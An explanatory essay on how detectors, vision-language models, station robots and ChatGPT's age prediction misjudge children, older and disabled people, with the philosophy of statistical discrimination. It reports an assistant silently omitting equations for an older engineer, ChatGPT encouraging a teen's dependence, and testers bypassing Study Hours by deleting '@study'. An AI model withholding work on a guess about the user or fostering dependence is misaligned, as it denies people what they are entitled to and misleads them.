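Many wheelchair users can walk. They use a chair for distance, pain or fatigue and may stand up to reach a shelf, so a system that treats a wheelchair as proof that its user can't walk will misjudge them. The Montréal dataset comes closest to covering them with its category for people pushing an empty wheelchair, for which YOLOX scored 27.3. But that label doesn't distinguish a man pushing his own chair from a porter returning one to the ward. A robot that uses the chair to judge who needs help might offer help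 to the porter and ignore the man, or tell the man to sit down.

Adults with dwarfism can be misclassified earlier, when annotators label the data. Street-scene datasets don't include dates of birth, so annotators judge from a person's build whether to label them a child or an adult. In one widely cited fairness study, described below, two annotators agreed almost perfectly on these labels. This shows that they applied the same visual standard, but both could have labelled the 1.30-metre taxi passenger a child. Software trained on such labels would learn the mistake, and a test using the same labels would count it as correct.

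Correctly recognising a mobility aid still leaves much unknown about what its user can do. One cane user may step over a cracked slab that makes another turn back. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) collected 8,883 judgements from 135 mobility-aid users about whether they could get along particular stretches of pavement. Among cane users and walker users, each person's general tendency to answer yes or no explained more of the variation in answers than the picture of the pavement did.

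### Pedestrians whom detectors miss

A vehicle first has to detect that a person is there. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) tested 24 leading methods and found that all of them missed children more often than adults.

In the best-known study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. They counted a person as missed if no predicted box overlapped the true one by more than half. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of adults and 43.89% of children.

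| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |

*Four of the eight detectors tested by Li and colleagues.*

The relative gap between children and adults differed between good and bad detectors. PRNet missed many people of all ages, and children about 1.4 times as often as adults. Faster R-CNN missed children about five times as often as adults, but it missed far fewer people overall, so a child was still much less likely to be missed by it than by PRNet. Li and colleagues think size is part of the reason for the gap, since children take up fewer pixels and the people detectors miss tend to be small in the picture. At night the average miss rate for children rose to 63%, against 38% for adults. The figures for children are less certain because the collections contained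 only 591 labelled children, compared with more than 19,000 adults.

News coverage also reported that the detectors were worse at spotting people with darker skin. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* gave a gap of 7.52%, taken from the first version of the study. In the revised version, the detectors miss light-skinned people slightly more often, by an average of 0.44 percentage points. The gap for children barely changed, from 19.62 to 20.14 points. People still cite the two findings together, although the revised version supports only the one about children.

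Looking old seems to affect detection much less than being small does. In *FACET* (2023), a fairness benchmark, a standard detector found about 98% of people in each age group (younger, middle-aged and older, as perceived by annotators) when the test required only a rough match between predicted and labelled boxes.

Newer tests have mostly examined factors other than disability. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors, including three recent YOLO models, and found that hiding a person's lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body. They also found that the detectors were biased against people seen from the side or standing with their legs parallel. The study did not compare disabled people with others, but a wheelchair often hides part of its user's legs, so some wheelchair users are probably harder to detect.

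AAA (2025), the American motoring organisation, tested the automatic pedestrian braking in new cars on a closed course at 25 miles per hour. After dark, the systems failed to detect a pedestrian dummy about 40% of the time, according to Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025). This is better evidence about real cars than a test on still photographs, but AAA used only an adult-sized dummy, so we can't tell from the results how often the same cars would miss a child or a wheelchair user. Children are also still scarce in the training data. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) points out that the standard datasets lack age labels and often fail to represent young pedestrians across different conditions.

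For wheelchair users, researchers have mostly published average precision rather than miss rates, so their figures cannot be compared directly with those for children. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested software that traces people's outlines in simulated streets. An off-the-shelf model scored 8.9 for wheelchair users and 30.2 for pedestrians without aids. After training on simulated scenes that included wheelchairs, the model scored 31.3 and 62.8. On 383 real photographs, the off-the-shelf model scored 22.5 and 48.8.

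In the 2026 Montréal test, by contrast, most detectors scored higher for wheelchair users than for other pedestrians. The camera there was fixed, the same few wheelchairs appeared throughout, and the detectors only had to draw a box around each person, not an exact outline. A detector also loses points if it boxes a cane user correctly but labels them an ordinary pedestrian, although a car relying on it would still detect a person in the road. The results therefore seem to show that detectors can learn to find wheelchair users when the training pictures include them, but not that they would do so reliably on an unfamiliar street.

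Disability groups doubt that carmakers have done this training. Tyson (2025), in *DREDF Remarks on Autonomous Vehicle Policy at National Council on Disability*, told a US government advisory body that the data often leave out wheelchair users. She also mentioned modelling and anecdotes in which automated vehicles sped up when they encountered a wheelchair user. The anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but AAA's choice of dummy suggests that the usual safety tests wouldn't detect the problem.

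### Image models and disability

A vision-language model responds to images and text in words, so its errors can be more elaborate than a wrong label. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) gave 15 such models 200 synthetic pictures of people at work and in everyday activities. They asked each model to describe the person, then asked again about the same picture, adding that the person may have a disability. They repeated this second step for nine kinds of disability.

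The models' descriptions changed when the prompt mentioned a disability. In the researchers' example, once the prompt mentioned mental health, a model described someone working in a tidy office as withdrawn and tense, and the lighting as possibly reflecting emotional strain. Another language model compared each pair of descriptions and marked those in which the mention of disability had added unsupported inferences. It marked 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94% for the small open model Gemma 3 4B. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at under 3%, but it also fully or partly declined to describe the person in 42% of cases. Pitying descriptions, which cast the person as less able, were much rarer, at under 14% for every model.

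Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages are probably out of date. The experiment tested what models do after someone suggests a disability, not whether they can recognise one. It is still relevant to any design in which a detector passes a label such as "may have a cognitive disability" to a language model, because the language model may add invented details. Panda and colleagues found that more careful prompts and further training reduced the problem substantially.

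There is less evidence on recognition itself. One of the four models in the wheelchair study was a vision-language encoder, the part of a vision-language model that converts pictures into numbers, with a simple classifier on top. It correctly distinguished manual from powered chairs in 75.6% of photographs. About 76% of the chairs were manual, so a program that always answered "manual" would have scored just as well. The encoder still detected some difference between the two types, since it recognised 61% of the powered chairs and the constant answer would recognise none. Full models that can reason about a picture may do better.

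### Why a car can afford more false alarms than a helper

If a car's software mistakes a fit adult at the kerb for a frail one and slows down, the pedestrian loses nothing, has nothing to refuse and may never know. If the station robot makes the same mistake and takes the adult by the arm, it has interfered with someone who didn't ask for help.

As a rough rule, giving extra care does more good than harm, on average, when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, where *p* is the probability that the person needs the care, *M* is the harm of a miss and *F* is the harm of a false alarm. This means acting when *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). If hitting a pedestrian is 999 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow when the probability is above one in a thousand. If seizing a capable person's arm is about as bad as leaving someone without a guide, the robot should be more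 than 50% sure. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats being grabbed as just another harm to be weighed, which many disabled people would reject. Even on these terms, a detector accurate enough for a car may be far too inaccurate for a robot that touches people.

*ROD-Dataset* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a device that warns visually impaired or distracted pedestrians about obstacles. Users can ignore the buzz of a false alarm, but they may walk into an obstacle the device misses. The device detects objects such as hydrants and parked cars and does not assess its user.

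A self-driving car should avoid everybody, so it often doesn't need to identify who is disabled, but doing so can help it predict movement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a visually impaired pedestrian may take longer to explore tactile cues at a crossing, and a car that recognised the impairment could wait. If the car is wrong, its passengers lose a few seconds. A false alarm can also lead to sudden braking and a collision from behind, but most of that risk falls on people other than the pedestrian.

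How a machine uses its judgement about a person matters more than whether the machine is a vehicle. A driverless taxi that mistakes a small woman on the pavement for a child does her no harm by slowing down, but it restricts her if it acts on the same mistake by refusing to carry her until an adult arrives.

In 2019 a delivery robot in Pittsburgh waited on the kerb ramp at a crossing and blocked a doctoral student in a wheelchair from getting off the road. Zhang and colleagues recount that she had to wait in moving traffic. The robot needed only to get out of her way, not to help her. It could have stayed out of every pedestrian's way, without classifying anyone, if its designers had programmed it to keep off ramps.

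### More data, less privacy

To miss fewer disabled people, developers need more pictures and recordings of them, but these reveal disabilities that many people would prefer to keep private. According to Zhang and colleagues, disabled pedestrians are rare in footage from vehicle fleets, studies that recruit them are expensive, and researchers seldom share the results because of privacy concerns.

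Using actors is one way round this, as with the students in Montréal. Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues (2022) also recorded able-bodied people, 34 of them, using wheelchairs, walkers, crutches and canes at a campus crossroads. This spares disabled people from being filmed, but the recordings don't show how they actually move. Simulation has a similar drawback. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model further on simulated streets alone, it scored 5.1 for wheelchair users in real photographs, compared with 30.3 for a model also trained on real pictures.

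Other researchers film real people and remove detail. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a hospital dataset that relies on depth readings partly for privacy. Ahmed and colleagues blurred every face they detected, but they also stress how much wheelchairs differ from one another, and a neighbour might well recognise a customised chair without seeing its owner's face. They left out 116 pictures that showed children, which protects the children but prevents anyone from using the dataset to check how software treats a child in a wheelchair.

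Silhouettes can still help identify people. McDaniel, Pal and colleagues plan to publicly release their participants' silhouettes, which they describe as preserving privacy because the face and clothing are removed. But they built their frailty classifier from models that other researchers had developed to identify people by their walk, using silhouettes. Someone with such a model and another video of a participant might be able to match the video to the silhouettes and learn that a named person is frail.

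Some disabled people may decide the exchange is worth it. The University of Maryland's *Capturing How Blind Pedestrians Navigate Their Environments to Expand Accessibility* describes BlindWays, a set of motion recordings of blind people navigating real streets. Its makers noticed that most datasets of human movement include only sighted people, which makes it harder for automated vehicles to predict what a blind pedestrian will do.

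Volunteers for a dataset like this can be told what it is for and can refuse, but the people a finished system scans in the street usually can't. A car trained on the volunteers' recordings could recognise all passers-by simply as people and discard each image once it had driven past. A helper that records who looked frail, and where, exposes far more people, including those it wrongly judged frail.

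## From group membership to individual need

Even a perfect detector would show only that a passenger was, for example, over 70 or used a wheelchair. A robot could use this to guess whether the passenger wants help, but the accuracy of its guess would depend on what share of people in that group want it.

### A station with 1,000 passengers

In an invented example, 1,000 passengers use a station one morning, and 200 of them are over 70. Thirty of those 200 (15%) want help with something, such as a bag or a ticket machine, and so do 32 of the 800 younger passengers (4%).

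A robot that can tell age perfectly helps every passenger over 70. It reaches 30 people who want help and imposes on 170 who don't. It also misses all 32 younger passengers who want help, slightly more than half of all those who want it.

A less accurate reader correctly flags 90% of the older passengers and wrongly flags 5% of the younger ones. That is 180 older passengers and 40 younger ones, or 220 in all. If its mistakes are unrelated to who wants help, about 27 of the 180 want it, and one or two of the 40. So about 29 of the 220, or 13%, want help.

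Replacing this reader with the perfect one raises the share only from 13% to 15%, because most of the false alarms come from the rule that people over 70 want help. The perfect reader just applies that rule more consistently.

### Bayes' theorem

These figures follow from Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how likely something is in the light of evidence. Let *W* mean that a passenger wants help and *O* that the passenger is over 70. P(*W* | *O*) is the probability of *W* given *O*, and the theorem is:

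P(*W* | *O*) = P(*O* | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*O*)

The chance that an older passenger wants help equals the share of help-wanting passengers who are older, times the share of all passengers who want help, divided by the share of all passengers who are older. In the station, 30 of the 62 passengers who want help (48%) are over 70. Since 6.2% of all passengers want help and 20% are over 70, the chance is 0.48 × 0.062 / 0.2, or 15%.

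People over 70 made 48% of the requests for help, but only 15% of passengers over 70 want help. A station manager who noticed the first figure could easily confuse it with the second and conclude that nearly half of older passengers want help.

Another version of the theorem makes it easier to compare cues. It multiplies the odds that a passenger wants help, here 62 to 938, or about 1 to 15, by the cue's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more common the cue is among people who want help than among people who don't. Among passengers who want help, 48% are over 70, compared with 18% of those who don't, so the likelihood ratio for being over 70 is about 2.7, and the odds become 30 to 170. A cue with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however accurately a machine detects it.

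### Someone struggling with a bag

Now suppose that half of the passengers who want help are visibly struggling with a bag, compared with 2% of those who don't want it, and that both proportions are the same at every age. Visible struggling then has a likelihood ratio of 25 for wanting help.

| What the robot's software has to go on | Chance that the passenger wants help |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
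| Flagged by the less accurate age reader | 13% |
| Over 70 | 15% |
| Struggling with a bag | 62% |
| Over 70 and struggling | 82% |
| Younger and struggling | 51% |
| Over 70 and not struggling | 8% |

*Invented figures.*

A robot that helped everyone who was struggling would reach 31 of the people who want help and impose on about 19 others, whereas the perfect age reader reached 30 and imposed on 170. This comparison is slightly unfair because it assumes that software can always tell when someone is struggling. If the struggle detector were as error-prone as the less accurate age reader, catching 90% of people who are struggling and wrongly flagging 5% of those who aren't, it would flag about 92 people, of whom 29 want help. The less accurate age reader flagged 220 people to find the same number.

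Age is still of some use in predicting who wants help. Among struggling passengers, the chance of wanting it is 51% or 82%, depending on age. But a young man struggling with a suitcase is about six times as likely to want help as a 75-year-old woman walking comfortably.

This robot would miss half of the people who want help, because they aren't struggling with a bag. Some of them may be lost, which is harder to see because a person staring at a departure board may just be early.

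### The case for using group averages

Statistical discrimination means using a statistic about a group as a proxy for information about one of its members. Scholes distinguishes it from "taste" discrimination, in which someone, such as an employer, acts on a personal prejudice against a group. A station company that programs its robots to help everyone over 70 is using age as a proxy for need, though its intentions may be entirely good.

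The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry describes "paternalistic discrimination", where someone gives a person a benefit because of a trait and without their consent. Its example is a ban on women doing a job that people think is dangerous. Some philosophers argue that the ban still disadvantages the women in one respect, because they lose authority over their own affairs. The 170 passengers could also complain of losing that authority.

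The argument for using group averages is that they are accurate and help identify people who want help. Passengers over 70 are nearly four times as likely to want help as younger passengers. If a robot has time to approach only 200 people, it will reach 30 who want help by choosing the over-70s, but about 12 by choosing at random.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote the best-known defence of such generalisations, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. According to a review of the book, he argues that they are often at least as accurate as individual assessments, because people who assess individuals each weigh the evidence in their own way. A porter who goes by instinct, for example, may help whoever smiles at him. Generalisations are also cheaper, and people often see the resulting decisions as more uniform and fair.

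Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, regards inferring hidden traits from visible ones as a universal and generally permissible way of thinking. He also doubts that ignoring a sensitive characteristic makes a decision fair. On average, women cause fewer traffic accidents than men, but they pay the same for insurance when insurers must ignore gender. Large datasets also nearly always contain proxies for whatever the designers leave out. If a station company removed the age reader, its robots might still learn to approach people with grey hair.

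Hinsch thinks the main problem with statistical discrimination is that it uses too little information. If women leave careers for family reasons more often than men do, an employer may hesitate to promote an ambitious woman who has never considered leaving. She can reasonably ask the employer to look at her education and record as well. On this view, the robot should consider the bag as well as the person's age.

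Information about the bag is also statistical, though. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, discuss this challenge using the example of someone who calls another person "sweetie". We infer that the two are a couple only because people who talk that way usually are. In the same way, we infer that a struggling passenger wants help because struggling passengers often do. The bag is better evidence than age because its likelihood ratio is much higher. It is also more directly related to the need, since a heavy bag is a reason to want help, while being 75 is at most a sign that someone might want it.

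### Treating people as individuals

People who object to group averages often say they want to be treated as individuals. *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, on which treating someone as an individual means letting all the relevant and reasonably available information about them inform how one treats them. By this definition, the age-only robot fails to treat people as individuals whenever its camera also shows who is struggling. But Beeghly points out that one could also fail to use all the available information about a cup in one's cupboard, and that would not wrong the cup. The definition therefore doesn't explain why people are owed more than objects are.

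The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, offers an explanation based on autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. He gives two conditions for treating someone as an individual. The character condition requires giving reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how the person has used their autonomy. The agency condition requires that predictions about the person's choices not disparage their capacity to choose. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson compares ignoring a person's choices to judging a work of art while disregarding what the artist did to the raw materials. One of his examples is an employer who rejects a job applicant because of a criminal record, despite obvious evidence that the applicant has turned his life around.

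The AI assistant seems to have violated the character condition when it left out the equations for the grey-haired engineer. He had asked it to check a load calculation, which is good evidence that he has spent years learning to do such calculations. The station robot similarly ignored the blind traveller's decision to head for the stairs.

Eidelson's account allows the use of age or disability. He developed the later version to argue against US Supreme Court justices who think that treating people as individuals requires the government to ignore race. In his view, respect can require including more facts about a person but never excluding true and relevant ones. Understanding a person's choices sometimes requires knowing how others have treated them because of their race. Something similar probably holds for disability. If a deaf passenger doesn't answer a spoken question, software that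 ignores deafness might record the silence as a refusal.

The character condition also gives less support than one might expect to relying on a person's struggle with a suitcase, because struggling isn't a choice that expresses character. Waving away a porter is much better evidence of what the person has decided, even though it would add little to an estimate of the bag's weight.

Beeghly replies to Eidelson with the example of a man who rides a bus past a restaurant, sees gay rights protesters outside, and thinks of them as degenerates. He can't get off to learn about their lives, so he isn't ignoring any reasonably available evidence of their choices. He also thinks they chose to act as they did, so he doesn't deny their capacity to choose. He meets both of Eidelson's conditions, but he is plainly doing something wrong.

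This shows that failing to treat people as individuals can't be the whole explanation of wrongful stereotyping. Beeghly acknowledges that Eidelson never claimed it was, and she accepts that it may explain some cases. Her example still raises a problem for using the character condition as a design standard. A robot with a poor camera and no microphone has very little evidence about anyone's choices, so it could meet the condition while deciding whom to help by age alone. Designers could therefore satisfy the condition by building robots that perceive less. The best answer is probably to count evidence as available if the designers could easily have provided it, and a robot that can speak can get the evidence by asking.

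Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, object instead that locking someone up can violate their autonomy without disregarding their individuality, so the two wrongs can't be the same. They prefer to say that we should treat people as agents in the right capacity, which is sometimes as members of a group that acts together. If a walking club for retired people has arranged to carry its own luggage, a robot that approaches each member separately has overlooked a decision they made together.

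The distinction matters for the blind traveller because she could object to being grabbed by a robot even if its software had a complete record of her habits and weighed it properly.

### Whether a belief can wrong someone

In *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, the philosopher Rima Basu thinks people can wrong one another by what they believe, even if they never act on it. In her main example, Jim, a guest at a conference dinner, asks a philosopher returning from the toilet where his water is. Most of the philosophers there are white and most of the waiters aren't, so Jim has taken this non-white philosopher for a waiter. Basu thinks that even if his evidence supported the belief and he meant no harm, he should apologise for taking the attitude of a scientist predicting an object's behaviour when he should have been relating to a colleague.

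Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it is true and the person never learns of it. A racist hermit finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev in some rubbish and concludes that he smells of curry. Sanjeev has just been cooking curry, so the belief is true, and he will never learn of it, but Basu thinks the hermit still wrongs him. She also considers Sherlock Holmes, who infers strangers' habits from their calluses and stains. His evidence is good and he is nearly always right, yet the people he meets feel insulted.

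Basu thinks we owe particular care to people who depend more on others' recognition for their self-respect, including people who face prejudice because of a disability. But she doesn't condemn all prediction, because caring for someone can involve predicting what they will want.

Enoch and Spectre give the most thorough reply in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"). They see why the examples seem convincing, but think the wrong always lies in something connected to the belief, such as a racist attitude or a failure to look for more evidence, rather than in the belief itself.

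They divide the reasoning in cases like Jim's into steps, which can be adapted to the station:

1. Fifteen per cent of passengers over 70 want help.
2. An arbitrarily chosen passenger over 70 has a 15% chance of wanting help.
3. This woman has a 15% chance of wanting help.
4. This woman wants help.

The third step doesn't follow from the second unless there is reason to think the woman is typical of older passengers. She may be wearing running shoes and carrying nothing. The move from the third step to the fourth is much harder to justify. The statistics at least supported Jim's inference, but 85% of the older passengers don't want help. A rule that treats them as if they did fails ordinary standards of evidence, so we can reject it without identifying a new kind of moral wrong.

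Basu's view is harder to defend where the evidence is strong. Imagine a care home where 95% of residents want an arm to hold on the stairs. A new carer mistakenly believes that Mrs Ellis does too. She may well resent the belief, even if he never acts on it. Enoch and Spectre would say that he may have owed it to her to find out more, but that the belief itself did not wrong her.

They also raise problems for the idea that it can be morally wrong to believe what the evidence requires. Someone who tried to follow this idea would have to think, "The evidence shows that she wants help, but for moral reasons I won't believe it", which hardly seems coherent. The view could also undermine itself. If believing it had bad political effects, that would, by its own standard, be a reason not to believe it.

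Much of the dispute over the first problem does not apply to machines, though the problem seems serious in the abstract. The designers responsible for a robot have never heard of the woman in running shoes. They collected data and wrote a rule that moves a gripper. These are actions, and Enoch and Spectre agree that actions can wrong people. Even a system that labelled passengers "probably confused" and never used the label would have made a record that someone could later read.

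### Moral encroachment

Moral encroachment is the view that higher moral stakes raise the amount of evidence a belief requires. It is a rival to evidentialism, which Basu (2021) describes as the view that what one should believe depends on the evidence. Suppose a woman who hasn't had a drink in eight months comes home smelling of wine because someone spilled a glass on her. According to moral encroachment, her partner needs stronger evidence to believe that she is drinking again than to believe that she is biting her nails again. Likewise, a carer would need more evidence to conclude that a resident can't manage her own money than to conclude that she takes sugar in her tea.

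In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) use moral encroachment to explain how a belief can wrong someone without morality conflicting with good reasoning. On their view, a belief that wrongs the person it is about is always unjustified, partly because the moral stakes increase the evidence it needs. This view is meant to avoid a dilemma that *How can beliefs wrong* (2020) describes. If a moral duty requires people to believe something regardless of the evidence, it seems to be the wrong kind of reason for a belief. But if it only requires them to follow the evidence, it adds nothing to good reasoning.

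Enoch and Spectre's strongest objection concerns probabilities. Suppose the woman's partner goes from 10% to 80% confident that she is drinking, without concluding that she is. She would probably be offended for the same reason as before. Yet the stakes are supposed to raise the amount of evidence needed for outright belief, which the partner hasn't formed. It is much harder to argue that high stakes should stop someone from becoming more confident when the evidence supports it.

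This objection is especially strong for software, which often produces a score such as 0.8 rather than an outright belief. The stakes can still affect the score at which a robot acts, as in the earlier comparison of the harms of a miss and a false alarm. But an evidentialist can accept that, because it is a rule about action. Very strong evidence is also a problem for moral encroachment. If the care home's software gave a 99.9% probability that Mrs Ellis wanted an arm, that might meet even a raised standard of evidence, and her resentment would need some other explanation.

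### Whether equal error rates would answer the objections

Developers often test software for fairness by comparing its error rates across groups. Here the false alarm rate is the share of people who don't want help but are picked anyway, and the miss rate is the share of people who want help but aren't picked. The table compares three rules for the station, and the third picks people by lottery.

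| Rule | False alarm rate: over 70 / younger | Miss rate: over 70 / younger | Share of those helped who wanted it: over 70 / younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone over 70 | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 15% / nobody helped |
| Help everyone who is struggling | 2% / 2% | 50% / 50% | 82% / 51% |
| Help one passenger in ten at random | 10% / 10% | 90% / 90% | 15% / 4% |

*Invented figures, assuming perfect detection of age and struggling.*

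The age rule performs as badly as it could, and it would still do so if the age reader were equally accurate for men and women, or for different ethnic groups.

The struggling rule has equal error rates for both age groups, but the last column differs because older passengers were more likely to want help. Hinsch thinks that column is the right measure of procedural fairness, so by his standard the rule is unfair to younger passengers. To equalise it, the robot would need stronger evidence before helping a younger person, and would probably miss more younger people who want help. As long as the groups differ in how many people want help, a robot that helps some people who want it and some who don't can't equalise all three columns.

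Equal error rates wouldn't satisfy Eidelson. The error rates in the lottery are equal, but the robot pays no attention to anything that anyone has chosen. Equal rates wouldn't satisfy Basu either, since Holmes makes almost no errors and still insults people. Moral encroachment might even require unequal rates. If a wrong presumption of incompetence harms disabled people more than others, the robot should need more evidence before making it about a disabled person, and its false alarm rate for disabled people should be lower.

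Equal error rates are a better answer to the complaint that some people repeatedly face wrong assumptions. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* discusses a judge who mistook Bryan Stevenson, a Black lawyer, for a defendant. Even if most Black people in that courtroom were defendants, Stevenson would still have suffered the accumulated insult of such presumptions. Hinsch similarly argues that one biased employer does a woman limited harm if she can easily find work elsewhere, and that the distinctive wrong of discrimination comes from meeting the same bias nearly everywhere. Under the age rule, a healthy 75-year-old commuter gets unwanted help on every journey, and in every station if other companies buy the same software.

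The struggling rule spreads its false alarms evenly between the age groups, but the 19 passengers it wrongly helps could be the same 19 every morning. Some might have a tremor or an uneven gait that makes them look as though they are struggling when they are managing well.

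## What AI systems change when they think a user is a child, old or disabled

The invented station robots could respond to a passenger they classified as vulnerable only by helping, but an AI assistant has more options. Software that classifies a user as a child, old or disabled can change its tone, simplify its language, give different advice, withhold content or functions, or alert someone else. A robot can also move the person or do a task for them. What a wrongly classified person loses depends on how the system responds and whether they can tell that it has done so.

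ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is the main case in public use. It sorts users into adults and under-18s by their behaviour rather than their appearance, and uses a camera only if a user disputes the result. But the later steps are much the same as for a robot that reads faces.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses how long an account has existed, what times of day the user is active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. A user who gave an adult date of birth at sign-up can still be given the teen version, and an account can later move from the adult version to the teen one if the prediction changes.

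Each of these signals is weak evidence. A new account used to ask about quadratic equations at five in the afternoon may belong to a 15-year-old, a parent helping with homework or a teacher preparing a lesson. When the system isn't confident or has too little information, it defaults to the under-18 version, much as shop staff ask for ID from anyone who looks younger than a set age.

The January announcement gives no error rates, either for adults mistaken for teenagers or for teenagers mistaken for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adult subscribers were being put in teen mode, but doesn't say how many. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so misjudging even one adult in a hundred would affect millions of adults. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky listed how well OpenAI detects teenagers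 who give a false age among the things nobody outside the company knew in August 2026.

Their organisation, Common Sense Media, is an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. For its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*, published that October, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and used them as young adolescents would, to see whether ChatGPT would switch them to teen mode. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. No account was switched. The testers then wrote that they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts still counted as adult.

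The prediction model may need more than a week of history, and it may give a lot of weight to the age a user states at sign-up. But "I'm 13" is about as clear a cue as software will get, and the language model writing the replies evidently detected it. The user's category still didn't change, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of defaulting to the safer version when in doubt.

### How a misjudged adult gets out

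When an updated prediction moves someone into teen mode, OpenAI sends them an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. The settings also show which age category the account is in. The grey-haired engineer's assistant, by contrast, left out the equations without any notice.

To leave teen mode, an adult must verify their age with Persona, an outside company. Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. If it confirms that the person is 18 or over, ChatGPT removes the teen protections and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. In its January announcement, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in teen mode would always have a fast, simple way to leave it. The help page now says that verification isn't available for every account, but that adults moved into teen mode by an updated prediction can verify at any time.

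OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age prediction from Persona, but not the selfie or the document. A selfie can't show a date of birth, so Persona presumably estimates age from the face, with some error. Appearance therefore matters again when a user appeals. A 19-year-old who is put in teen mode for asking about exams may be unable to leave it if they look 16 and have no passport or driving licence.

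Some adults object to the age verification procedure itself. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar would rather cancel their subscription than provide a selfie. Persona deletes the pictures within seven days, and users can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections on without verifying their age. But an adult who wants the adult version back has to give a company more personal information to correct a guess they didn't ask for.

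### Withheld content and functions

OpenAI has called the under-18 version ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and features that OpenAI turns on for certain accounts, not a separate app. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says users get it automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

The filter reduces graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and material that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming. Teenagers can't turn it off. Many adults mistaken for teenagers would hardly notice it, but a crime novelist or someone writing a memoir about an eating disorder might. They lose access to material they are entitled to, and may have to explain to a chatbot why they want it. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says that adults on the free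 and Go plans may see advertisements and teenagers don't, so adults on those plans who are mistaken for teenagers get the small benefit of avoiding them.

Other features encourage users to learn. Study mode gives hints and questions instead of answers. Homework reminders suggest Study mode when someone seems to be looking for a shortcut, and parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study mode. In Common Sense Media's tests with Study mode off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs, and ChatGPT went on to complete the assignment in all 80 of them. Study Hours work by putting "@study" at the start of each message. When the testers deleted it, ChatGPT did all the homework.

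The weakness of these restrictions helps adults who are mistaken for children. A 40-year-old evening student who gets a homework reminder can click past it and lose a few seconds. The refusals of sexual role play held up throughout the tests, so they protect children better, but a misjudged adult can't get past them without verifying their age. Restrictions that are harder for children to avoid will usually also be a greater burden on misjudged adults, unless those adults can easily correct the category.

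### Tone and simplification

Someone who gets simplified language they don't need loses detail and time, and may feel insulted. Gerontologists know this from elderspeak. In the tests, a teen mode had nearly the opposite problem.

Common Sense Media ran the same mental-health prompts before and after the August launch. The replies became about half as long but harder to read. Their average Flesch-Kincaid score, which estimates a US school grade from sentence and word length, rose from 8.1 to 9.7. The average across all prompts run after the launch was 11.0. One reply used the medical name for a phantom smell, phantosmia, and mentioned other neurological causes. The testers also found no detectable difference between the replies to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

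OpenAI's December 2025 principles for users under 18 call for treating teenagers neither condescendingly nor as adults. A 17-year-old would probably find a reply written at a tenth-grade level respectful. But a 13-year-old who has just described symptoms of psychosis may not understand from a reply at that level that they need to see a doctor urgently. In this case, failing to simplify is more dangerous than sounding condescending, and it happens even though the system has the user's age right.

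The updated rules for under-18s also say that ChatGPT shouldn't encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The rules seem to have had little effect on its tone. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me", as it had before the launch.

### Alerts to parents

Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September 2026, disordered eating. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager normally has no linked parent, so misjudging age does little harm here. False alarms are more serious when the software misunderstands what a real teenager meant. For example, a mother could receive an alert about suicide because her daughter was asking on a friend's behalf or writing a story.

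A correct alert can also do harm. One of the invented teenagers in the tests, a 14-year-old called Amara, lived with an abusive father and said he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Detecting her age and suicidal thoughts doesn't establish whether the linked adult is safe. OpenAI says it limits what the alerts reveal, which may help a little, but a father like hers would still learn from the alert that something is wrong.

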